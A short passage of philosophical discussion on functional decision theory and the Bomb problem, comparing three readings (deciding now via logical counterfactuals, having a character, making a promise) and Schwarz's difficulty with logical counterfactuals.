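On the first reading, she sets the output by deciding now. According to a reply to Schmied, her decision determines that the situation with the bomb always had a negligible weight compared with the others. This reading needs logical counterfactuals, and Schwarz finds a further difficulty in them. If she supposes that FDT returned a different output in this problem, she has to know whether its outputs in other problems stay the same. If they don't, she might choose an act here because of its advantages in those other problems.

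The other two readings need no impossible suppositions, and a causal theorist can assess a character or a promise with an ordinary intervention at an earlier time. But once she sees the bomb, it is too late to form the character or make the promise. She can still act on one she already has, but if she has neither, only the first reading gives her a reason to take Left.
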